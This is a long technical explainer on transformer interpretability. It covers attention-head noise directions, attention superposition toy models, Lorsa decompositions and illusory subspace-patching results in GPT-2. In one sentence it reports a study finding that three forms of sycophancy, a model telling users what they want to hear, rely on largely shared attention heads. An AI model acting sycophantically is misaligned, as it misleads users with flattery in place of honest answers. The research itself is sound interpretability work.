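Here $m_k$ is the multiplier for direction $k$. The first term measures how far the altered model's predictions $p_M$ are from the original predictions $p$, and the second penalises every direction the altered model keeps. On three tasks, sparse sets of multipliers closely reproduced the original behaviour.

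Because a slice's multiplier applies to every token pair, this also tests whether the slice helps the head avoid wrong tokens. Many slices therefore seem dispensable on a given task. But the multipliers were fitted to one task at a time, and the penalty favours dropping anything unnecessary for that task. The same work finds that a single head can have several functions along different directions, so a slice with a multiplier of zero on one task may be important on another.

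In mGPT, circuits for different languages often use the same heads with different signals, so a slice that is noise for a head on English sentences may well be signal on French ones. To compare two circuits, Franco and colleagues labelled each connection with the slice it used and calculated the share of labelled connections that the circuits did not have in common. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The average difference between two languages' circuits correlated with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and genetic distance (0.88). There were only six language pairs, but Gemma-2 2B showed the same pattern.

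### Other components read the same directions

Franco and Crovella intervened in two ways. A *local* intervention changes only the input of one later head, while a *global* intervention changes the earlier head's output, so every later component receives the altered vector.

The global and local interventions often had different effects. In some cases the global one had the larger effect, presumably because several later heads used the same signal. In others the local one did, presumably because other components altered the signal on the way or compensated for its loss. Ablating all the traced signals from heads (0,9) and (0,11) had a large effect globally and a smaller one locally. Globally ablating both heads' signals together had a larger effect than ablating either head's alone.

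If a head's signal directions affect other components, its noise directions may too. Probably every direction affects some other component. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron reads one direction of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Unless their weights are very unusual, these neurons together respond to changes along almost any direction.

Some directions that are noise for a head's attention score may even be important to what the same head copies. A name mover uses its QK matrix to attend to the name it should copy, and its OV matrix to copy that name. The attention score could depend on general properties such as "this is a name" and "this name has not been repeated". The directions that distinguish "Mary" from "Susan" would then be noise for the score, or even lie in the QK matrix's null space. If we removed them from the key token, the head would still attend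 to the right place but copy the wrong thing.

The heads also seem to share some directions. Franco and Crovella (2025) report a surprising degree of coordination among attention heads, and Franco and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. A direction could therefore be noise for one head on a given pair of tokens while being signal for several others.

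### Normalisation couples all the dimensions

Even null-space directions are not completely inert, because the model rescales each stream vector before a head reads it. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and then divides by the length of the result. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors after the subtraction. If we fold the remaining constants into the weights, the attention score is

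$$s = \frac{m\,x^\top\Omega\,y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions. A null-space direction has no effect on the top of this fraction, but it can change the lengths on the bottom.

Changing the length of a query token's vector multiplies all of that token's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention sharper or flatter but doesn't change which key token scores highest. Changing the length of a key token's vector affects only that key token's score. Suppose two key tokens have scores of 20 and 19, and removing null-space components from the second makes its vector 10% shorter. Its score rises to 19/0.9, or about 21.1, so it now gets more attention than the first, although we removed nothing that the QK matrix uses.

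Menary and colleagues studied this kind of interference by writing a token's vector as a sum of parts, such as its position, its type and the type of the previous token. A head can read the position alone if the parts are linearly independent and the vector isn't normalised first. Normalisation before the head divides the reading by the length of the whole sum, so the reading also depends on the other parts.

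They prove that this dependence disappears only if each part has a constant length and the parts are at right angles, so that their squared lengths have a constant sum. This requirement is strict, because a constant length can't represent how strongly a property is present. Features in superposition generally don't meet it, because their directions overlap and the set of active features changes from token to token.

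To see how much this could matter, Menary and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers and then artificially changed the lengths of the vectors. With changes of up to 10%, the models' attention switched to a different token about 1% of the time, a jump they call *circuit collapse*. In the unaltered models, at least 90% of the lengths were within 20% of the typical value, but they did not show that this natural variation causes jumps. They expect a fully trained model to handle the interference on familiar inputs and think the interference is more likely to cause problems on unfamiliar ones.

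In GPT-2, Franco and Crovella's interventions were probably too small for this to matter much. Their local interventions also kept the scale fixed because they came after normalisation, while the global ones came before it. Removing a whole null space would have a much larger effect. If a token's vector were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, removing the 704 that a head's query side doesn't read would leave only 29% of its length. Normalisation would then make the remaining part about 3.5 times as large as before. An experimenter who wants to test only the removed directions therefore has to keep the original scale.

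One direction is inert for every component in GPT-2. If we add the same number to all 768 entries of a stream vector, normalisation removes it by subtracting the average, and the length it divides by doesn't change.

### Are weak directions disposable?

Another way to look for unused dimensions is to delete the weakest directions from the weights and see whether the model gets worse. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tried this on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They split the singular values of each weight matrix into ten groups by size and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text from books.

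Removing the largest 10% of values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In query, key and value matrices, smaller values mattered too, but the smaller they were, the less they mattered. In the MLPs' matrices, removing the smallest 10% hurt more than removing some of the middle groups. Staats and colleagues also found that the weakest directions in these matrices often matched directions along which the activations vary together, which would be unlikely if the weakest directions were random.

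These experiments don't directly measure the effect of noise slices. The directions they removed came from a layer's full query or key matrix, which combines all the layer's heads, and a direction that is weak there may not be a weak slice of any one head's QK matrix. Weak slices also aren't necessarily noise, since the slices that contribute most to a head's attention in Pythia are often among its weakest.

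Earlier results on small singular values seemed to conflict. Hsu and colleagues (2022) found them essential, while Sharma and colleagues (2023) improved some models' performance by removing them. Staats and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a particular task. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest 10% of singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy about the same, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply.

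They conclude that small singular values become important mainly during fine-tuning. However, only a model that is fine-tuned after the removal, rather than before it, has a chance to repair the damage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the small values were unimportant before fine-tuning, but it does show that a direction can look disposable because the model was allowed to adapt to losing it.

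*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) gives a clearer example of weak directions with a specific function. It orders the directions of the residual stream in LLaMa2 13B by how strongly they affect the final scores for output tokens, and splits them into 20 bands. The paper calls the contents of the last band *dark signals* because they have very little direct effect on those scores. But attention heads in many layers rely on them to produce attention sinks, so judging the band only by its direct effect would miss its function. The paper therefore designs filters that keep the last band along with the strongest ones and remove those in between.

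None of these experiments removes the noise slices of individual heads and tests the model on a broad range of tasks. The deletions in Pythia were tested on varied text but did not target individual heads, while the experiments on individual slices used only a few narrow tasks. A direct test would be to choose a head's noise slices on one task, delete them for all token pairs with the normalisation scale held fixed, and measure the head's attention and the model's predictions on unrelated text.

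## Can one computation be spread over several heads?

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and later layers receive only the sum. Several heads can therefore each do part of one computation. One head's output can even contain an error, as long as another head's output cancels it. An analysis that examines heads one at a time could miss a computation spread out in this way.

In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal research notes, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic suggested that functions might share attention heads in the way that features share dimensions. In *attention superposition*, a layer spreads one attentional function over several heads, and each head takes part in several functions. The term does not cover two heads that do the same job, which are only redundant, or a head that does three jobs by itself, which is only polysemantic.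 The analogy with features also requires more functions than heads, and it is doubtful that the first toy models met this requirement.

### One head predicts and another cancels

The toy models were one-layer transformers that learned *skip-trigrams*. These are rules such as "keep … in → mind": if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the next token is "mind". The researchers chose rules that conflict because they share their first token, as "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay" do. (The actual models used arbitrary tokens instead of words.)

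A single head that attends to "keep" can't implement both the rule that "keep … in" predicts "mind" and the rule that "keep … at" predicts "bay". Its OV matrix receives only the vector for "keep", so it writes the same output whether the current token is "in" or "at". At best, it gives "mind" and "bay" about half the probability each. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

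The team did not understand how these models worked until it studied a simpler version, which it described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of conflicting rules:

- Head 0 attends from the current token to itself and predicts the word that would complete the rule, whether or not "keep" is there.
- Head 1 attends to "keep" if it is there, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what head 0 writes.

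Suppose there are six possible next tokens and head 0 adds 5 to the output score of "mind":

| Text | Head 0 adds to "mind" | Head 1 adds to "mind" | Total | Probability of "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| "in" without "keep" | 5 | −5 | 0 | 17% |

In the second row, all six tokens score zero, so each gets a sixth of the probability. This is correct because the next token is random when no rule applies.

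Without head 1, the model would predict "mind" after every "in". We would miss this if we studied head 1 only on texts that contain "keep", where it writes nothing and removing it changes nothing.

After finding this solution, Anthropic's researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the right name for their example. Although the example has many rules, the model needs only two simple functions, predicting and cancelling, which it combines into a conditional one. It has two heads, so there are no more functions than heads.

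Trained models split the work less cleanly, with each of the two heads handling a subset of the rules. This resembles the two neurons in the introduction that both responded to two orthogonal features. In both cases, each unit is hard to read by itself, but that doesn't make it superposition.

### Heads that divide the tokens between them

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (Greenspan and Wynroe, 2023) gives two heads a task that depends on two earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, each numbered from 1 to 4, among irrelevant ones. Each of the ten possible pairs, counting repeats and ignoring order, has its own correct answer.

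Each head learned a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended only to the highest-ranked one in the sequence. The two heads' rankings were the reverse of each other. In one model, head 0's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and head 1's was 1, 4, 3, 2. If the two signal tokens in a sequence differ, the heads therefore attend to different ones.

Where a head attends also depends on which tokens are absent. If head 0 attends to 3, the sequence can't contain a 2, so the head can safely leave out the answer for the pair (2, 3). Suppose the signal tokens are 3 and 4, and each head adds 3 to the score of every answer that it can't rule out:

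| Answer for the pair | Head 0, attending to 3 | Head 1, attending to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (3, 3) and (1, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (4, 4) and (2, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each head raises the scores of two wrong answers as much as that of the right one, so the right answer stands out only when the heads' scores are added together. Softmax then gives the right answer about 83% of the probability, and larger scores would bring this closer to 100%.

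A commenter on the post objected that a single head with at least four dimensions could solve the task by attending equally to both signal tokens and, for each one, raising the score of every answer whose pair contains it. One of the two researchers agreed, and wrote that they no longer considered distributed representation and interference enough for "true" superposition. They added that two heads with only one dimension each could also solve the task perfectly, and called this case less trivial. The trained two-head models still divided the tokens between heads when each head had enough dimensions for the simpler method.

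### Five functions in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that is closer to the superposition of features. The model has two heads to implement five functions, each of which would normally take one head. Function $i$ has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, both random and sparse. For each function, the model learns a pair of numbers $m_i$, which set how much of the function to put into each head. It uses the same numbers to mix the attention patterns and the OV matrices.

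Let $y_{ij}$ be the result of attending with the pattern of function $i$ and copying with the OV matrix of function $j$. If we multiply out the mixtures and add the two heads, the output is

$$\sum_i \lVert m_i\rVert^2\,y_{ii} + \sum_{i\neq j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,y_{ij}$$

The first sum contains the five intended functions. The second contains the interference terms, which pair one function's attention pattern with another's OV matrix. As with features, the amount of interference depends on dot products, and five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other.

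After training, the five pairs of numbers formed a pattern that strongly reminded the researchers of the feature shapes in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They generally saw this only when the OV matrices were sparse. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues mention a toy model of this kind as part of the reason the team prioritized attention superposition.

The model receives the five attention patterns ready-made, but a real head has to produce its pattern with a softmax, which can't give the negative attention weights that some mixtures need. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary attention layer would learn the same arrangement.

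### Training constrains only the total

Heads can mix features even when the features don't overlap. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tests this with *factored sequence processes*. These are artificial sequences in which several hidden factors change independently and each affects the tokens. To predict the next token, a transformer has to keep a separate estimate of each factor's state.

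*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers give each factor its own subspace of the residual stream. The subspaces overlap almost completely before training and are at right angles by the end. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that attention heads need not specialise by factor in this way.

To see why, let $A^h_{ts}$ be the attention weight that head $h$ gives to token $s$ from token $t$, and let $P_f$ be the projection onto the subspace of factor $f$. The layer's total contribution to that factor at token $t$ is

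$$\sum_s\sum_h A^h_{ts}\,P_f\,W_O^hW_V^h\,x_s$$

The model's predictions depend on this sum, not on how the heads divide it. The paper's measure, *effective subspace attention*, combines the attention patterns with what the OV matrices carry into a subspace, and expresses the heads' joint contribution as a single number. In a simple case, head $h$ just multiplies factor $f$ by a constant $c_{hf}$, and we can calculate such a number as

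$$e_f(t,s) = \sum_h c_{hf}\,A^h_{ts}$$

Suppose the correct update for factor A takes 70% of its information from the latest token and 30% from the token before, while factor B needs only the latest token. Two heads could do this as follows:

| | Latest token | Token before |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective attention for A (0.5 × head 1 + 0.5 × head 2) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
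| Effective attention for B (1.25 × head 1 − 0.25 × head 2) | 1 | 0 |

Neither head has the right pattern for either factor, but the two heads add up to exactly the right pattern for both. A layer with one specialised head per factor would give the same output and therefore the same prediction loss. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, an effective weight can include negative contributions, as it does for B.

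In the experiments, some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one factor, and some contributed to several. This division depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the *spectrum* of the process, the eigenvalues that determine how quickly old tokens lose their relevance. If old tokens lose relevance at the same rate for two factors, one attention pattern suits both, so the factors can easily share a head. If the rates differ, the two factors need different weighted totals of the earlier tokens.

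The measure recovered the predicted computation even where individual heads looked uninterpretable. But the experimenters knew the factors in advance. Anyone using the measure on a language model would first have to find the right subspaces.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared language models trained from different random starting points and found that the residual stream was comparatively stable, while heads varied more, especially in the middle layers. We would expect this if training mostly constrains the heads' combined output. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads considerably more stable, so the training method also affects how computation is divided among heads.

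*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All three used largely the same heads. The form with the most compact representation in the residual stream had no dedicated head. Finding a small subspace for a behaviour therefore doesn't show that a small set of heads computes it.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

Finding an attention head with several functions is easier than showing that several heads share one function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the second piece of a long word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1. The head's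 activations for these three behaviours formed separate clusters.

A second head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions. It also responded to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue, but Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has one general function, finding content that the model has marked as relevant. Several features for relevant content were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Overlap inside a head can be useful because it lets the head treat different features as the same thing.

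He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate functions that share heads. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or *Lorsa*, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small units. Each unit reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$. At token $t$, its activation is

$$z_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,(w_v\cdot x_s)$$

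and it writes $z_t w_o$. For each token, Lorsa keeps only the units with the largest activations and adds up what they write. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the output of the original layer.

| Model | Heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token | Separate QK matrices in Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
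| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

About 25% of the units that He et al. obtained were spread over several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia predicts "you" when the current token came before "you" earlier in the text. It draws almost equally on heads (5,0) and (5,7), both induction heads. Neither head's attention pattern alone explains this unit.

Other units were narrower versions of known heads, such as induction heads for surnames or Italian text. In Llama, six units fetched the two numbers for the sum 36 + 62, three for each number. For 36, one responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In automated tests, Lorsa units were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. They scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, and the other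 15 showed no significant difference.

The 25% figure suggests attention superposition but doesn't measure it directly. If two heads do the same thing, Lorsa can merge them into one unit, which will then count as spread over both. Lorsa may also split one function into many units, as a sparse autoencoder can.

The units aren't fully separate either, because they share QK matrices, with 64 units per matrix in Pythia and 128 in Llama. He et al. originally wanted each unit to have its own one-dimensional QK matrix, but accuracy fell when they reduced the number of QK dimensions. They suggest that some functions may need many QK dimensions, since an induction head has to match many different previous tokens. Units that shared a QK matrix often had related functions, but sometimes had no clear connection.

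Most of Lorsa's units were inactive, despite an extensive search for better settings, so much of the computation was wasted. Lorsa also decomposes one layer at a time, so it can't find a function spread over several layers. Early attempts by He and colleagues to find units that affect later units' queries or keys failed. Such connections are central to the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries.

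### Do heads with overlapping subspaces do the same job?

Another way to look for cooperation is to compare the subspaces that heads read and write. In GPT-2 small, each head has four 64-dimensional subspaces, for its queries, keys, values and output. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare two of them by their *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on up to 64. The *projection kernel* is then

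$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 64 if the subspaces are identical and zero if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of around 0.1. Some overlap between heads is therefore expected by chance, and only values well away from 5.3 suggest a relationship.

The measure recovered several known connections in the IOI circuit. The output of S-inhibition head (8,10), for example, overlapped strongly with the queries of name mover (9,6), and the outputs of two previous-token heads overlapped with the keys of induction heads. It missed others, including connections from the duplicate-token heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The kernel counts all 64 angles equally, so a single direction shared by two heads adds at most 1 to its value, even if that direction carries everything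 important that passes between them.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether heads of the same class, such as two induction heads, have overlapping subspaces. A same-class pair overlapped more than a different-class pair about 81% of the time. But same-class pairs are very rare (only 15 of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads, for instance), so most pairs with a large overlap are still from different classes. When they ranked pairs by overlap, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of same-class pairs among the top-ranked ones, was only 0.047. The best of the other measures they tried reached 0.038.

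Heads with identical subspaces could do different jobs. If one head has the QK matrix $\Omega$ and another has $-\Omega$, they read the same query and key directions, but the tokens that score highest in one score lowest in the other. The kernel compares only which directions the heads can read, not how each head combines them.

Heads can also do similar jobs while using mostly separate subspaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into simpler components, examined several heads that attend to the previous token. Through their OV matrices, the heads seemed to read from largely distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. The paper treats this as weak evidence. The heads might copy different information about the same token, such as its spelling and part of speech, which would explain the separation.

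### Noise in one head can matter in the sum

In the two-factor example, head 2 contributes to factor B with a multiplier of only −0.25, in the opposite direction to the update. Someone looking at head 2 alone might well discard this contribution as noise. Without it, the effective attention for B would be 1.125 on the latest token and 0.125 on the token before, so irrelevant information would enter the estimate of B.

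The noise slices of a QK matrix can matter in the same way. Suppose five heads each give 20% of their attention to "Mary" and 14% to "John", and copy both names with equal strength. Their attention adds up to 1 for "Mary" and 0.7 for "John", so the model answers "Mary". Franco and Crovella's 2024 analysis would skip these cases because it doesn't count a head as firing on "Mary" at 20% attention.

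Now suppose each head has noise slices that hold down the scores of the other tokens. If we delete a head's noise slices, its attention to "Mary" falls to 10%, and the other tokens' shares rise in proportion. Deleting them in one head changes the totals to 0.9 for "Mary" and 0.72 for "John", so the model still answers "Mary". Deleting them in all five heads changes the totals to 0.5 for "Mary" and 0.79 for "John", so the model answers "John".

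Testing one head at a time would make all five sets of noise slices look harmless. Detecting their joint effect requires deleting the slices in several heads together, and it isn't obvious which heads to choose. The overlap between the heads' subspaces is at best a rough guide, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads can be grouped in too many ways to try them all.

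## Can patching a subspace switch on a pathway the model does not use?

Changing an activation along a few directions can change the model's answer even though those directions play no part in how the model normally reaches it. Subspace patching can therefore make unused directions look important. Deleting a head's noise slices one head at a time can cause the opposite error, making the slices look harmless when the model depends on them.

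### Patching along a direction, and learning which one

Suppose a component has activation $a$ on one input and $a'$ on another. Patching from the second input into the first along a direction $v$ of length one gives

$$a^{\text{patched}} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v$$

The new activation has the second input's value along $v$ and the first input's value along every direction perpendicular to $v$. For a subspace with several dimensions, we add $VV^\top(a'-a)$ instead, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

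*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace. The experimenter first proposes a variable that the model might compute, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and works out what the model should answer if that variable took its value from another sentence. DAS then rotates the activation space and swaps the first few rotated coordinates between pairs of sentences. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the model give the expected answers as often as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is the *interchange accuracy*.

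DAS judges a direction only by the model's final answers. Nothing in its objective requires the model to use that direction on ordinary inputs.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a patch along $v$ needs two things to succeed. The two inputs must differ along $v$, and changing the activation along $v$ must be able to affect the output. A direction can get these properties from two separate parts:

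$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})$$

The *disconnected* part varies with the feature, but no later component can read it. The *dormant* part can affect the output, but has almost the same value on all ordinary inputs. If later components read the activation through a matrix $W$, the patch changes what they receive by

$$\tfrac12\,\big(v_{\text{disc}}\cdot(a'-a)\big)\,W v_{\text{dorm}}$$

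The disconnected part determines the size of the change, and the dormant part lets that change affect the output. Patching along either part alone would do nothing, but patching along a mixture of them activates a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The effect is strongest when the two parts are mixed equally, because a mixture at angle $\alpha$ replaces the factor ½ with $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

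Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. It receives a number $x$, sets its hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Because the second unit is always zero, the output equals the third unit, which is $x$. The first unit also holds $x$ but does not affect the output.

Here is what happens when we patch from $x=3$ into $x=1$:

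| Patched part | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| First and second units together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

The hidden vectors differ by (2, 0, 2). The part of this difference along the direction (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0), so patching along that direction adds 1 to each of the first two units. The second unit has a weight of 2, so the output rises from 1 to 3. The third unit stays at 1.

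The direction (1, 1, 0) lies within the first two units, yet patching both units completely has no effect. Patching a subspace can therefore have less effect than patching a smaller subspace inside it.

Ablation has the same weakness. If we remove the component of (1, 0, 1) along this direction, we get (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of zero. Deleting the third unit also gives an output of zero.

### The experiment on names

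Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP is between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on later components.

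The experimenters used DAS on those activations, at the last word of the sentence, to find one direction that carried the order of the names. They trained it on two sentence templates and tested it on a third, with new names, places and objects. In the test, they patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch should make the model wrongly answer with the repeated name.

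They measured how much the patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in output score, as a percentage of the original lead. At 100% the two names score equally, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher.

| Patched part | Drop in preference for the right name | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
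| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unreadable part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Patching only the part of the direction that later components can read had less than a third of the full direction's effect. The readable and unreadable parts had similar lengths, 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The unreadable part also separated the two name orders much better than the readable part.

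Makelov and colleagues also examined the MLP's output along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention. This output depended only weakly on the order of the names before the patch, which made the dependence strong and reversed its sign.

The problem persisted with more dimensions. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the preference by 62%. When the experimenters split each of its directions into a readable and an unreadable part and patched all 200 resulting directions, the preference fell by only 17%. This resembles the three-unit example, where patching the first two units separately removes the effect of patching along their sum.

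Another possible explanation is that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name order but normally cancel, and patching only one stops them from cancelling. Such cancellation occurs elsewhere, for example between the slices of an attention head. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely here, partly because of an experiment with random weights. They fed the stream into an MLP with random weights, trained a DAS direction on its activations, and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. The effect was even stronger than with the real MLP's direction. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so finding a direction that works in the real MLP is poor evidence that the real MLP had learned anything about them.

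Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. The MLP's neurons pick up the first component's signal from the stream, and much of it ends up in dimensions that the output weights ignore. The output weights can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one that the second component reads. An MLP can therefore supply both parts of the mixture without taking part in the computation. This general argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the effect in only two tasks.

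### A direction that the model does use

The lower half of the table shows a more successful use of DAS, in the residual stream after layer 8. Here, the "readable" part of a direction is the part that the query weights of the three name movers can read. Together, these weights read 192 of the 768 dimensions. Keeping only the readable part of the learned direction barely weakened the patch.

Makelov and colleagues also calculated a direction without DAS. They took the gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the two names and averaged it over many sentences. The gradient gives the direction in the stream that shifts the name movers' attention most. The averaged direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction DAS learned, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along it reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5%.

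Patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching either the gradient direction or the whole residual stream. DAS may therefore have amplified the natural signal somewhat, but it doesn't seem to have created one.

The residual stream is a safer place to search than an MLP because all the information that earlier layers pass to later ones at that token goes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP by staying in the stream. The readable part of the stream is only an approximation, though. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the stream that every later component ignores, so they had to choose which components to count.

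The same trick could work at the input of a single attention head. Suppose one direction varies with a feature but lies in the null space of the head's query weights, while the head reads another direction that rarely varies. Patching along a mixture of the two would change the head's attention.

### Facts, and edits to facts

The second experiment concerned facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalled correctly. The pairs covered eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained a DAS direction in an MLP to replace one answer with the other, for example to make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They patched at the last token of the landmark's name.

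Patching along these directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the unreadable part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. The difference between two landmarks' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the unreadable part and about 0.4 with the readable part.

This result helps explain a puzzle about *rank-one editing*, which changes a fact by adding a matrix $c\,b^\top$ to an MLP's output weights $W$. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROME, in 2022. A year later, Hase and colleagues found that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

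A patch along $v$ adds $(v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,Wv$ to the MLP's output. If we set $c$ to this vector and choose $b$ so that $b\cdot a = 1$, the edit adds the same vector at that token. Every such patch therefore has a matching edit, including patches that work through a dormant pathway. The edit is permanent and also affects other tokens, but when Makelov and colleagues compared the two, the model's predictions differed very little.

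They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits with interventions along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions and the edits had similar effects. When they removed the unreadable part of the direction, the new fact's score, which is 1 when the model is certain of it, fell below 0.001. A successful edit in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

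In the three-unit network, changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 1) makes the output 3 when $x$ is 1. The edit succeeds by connecting the unused first unit. It also triples the output for every other input, so one should test an edit on more than the fact it was meant to change. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether related facts changed as they should.

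### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions are probably common but object to calling them illusions. They see them as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. (Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version of the paper they criticise.)

Their main argument is that the test with the readable part can reject a sound explanation. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the one that Makelov and colleagues call faithful. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third unit splits into a readable and an unreadable part:

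$$(0,0,1) = (0,\,0.4,\,0.2) + (0,\,-0.4,\,0.8)$$

Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the readable part alone keeps only 20% of the effect. Patching from 3 into 1 raises the output to 1.4 instead of 3, so the faithful direction fails the test.

This figure depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. If we rescale the readable part to that length, the output is 3 and the third unit passes the test, but so does the direction (1, 1, 0). The network has a single output, so there is only one readable direction, and patching along it replaces the output. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the third unit keeps. Neither calculation identifies the faithful direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't work as a definition.

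The test does work if we treat the first two units as an MLP and the third as the part of the residual stream that bypasses it. The MLP's output weights are then (0, 2). The readable part of the direction (1, 1) is the second unit, which is always zero, so patching along that part has no effect and the test correctly flags the direction. GPT-2's architecture provides this boundary between the MLP and the stream.

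Without such a boundary, nothing in the network favours the third unit. Makelov and colleagues show this by rotating the axes of the hidden layer. We can describe the same network using three other perpendicular directions, each scaled to length one:

| Direction | Value on an ordinary input | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.71$x$ | 1.41 |
| (−1, 1, −2) | −1.22$x$ | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.73 |

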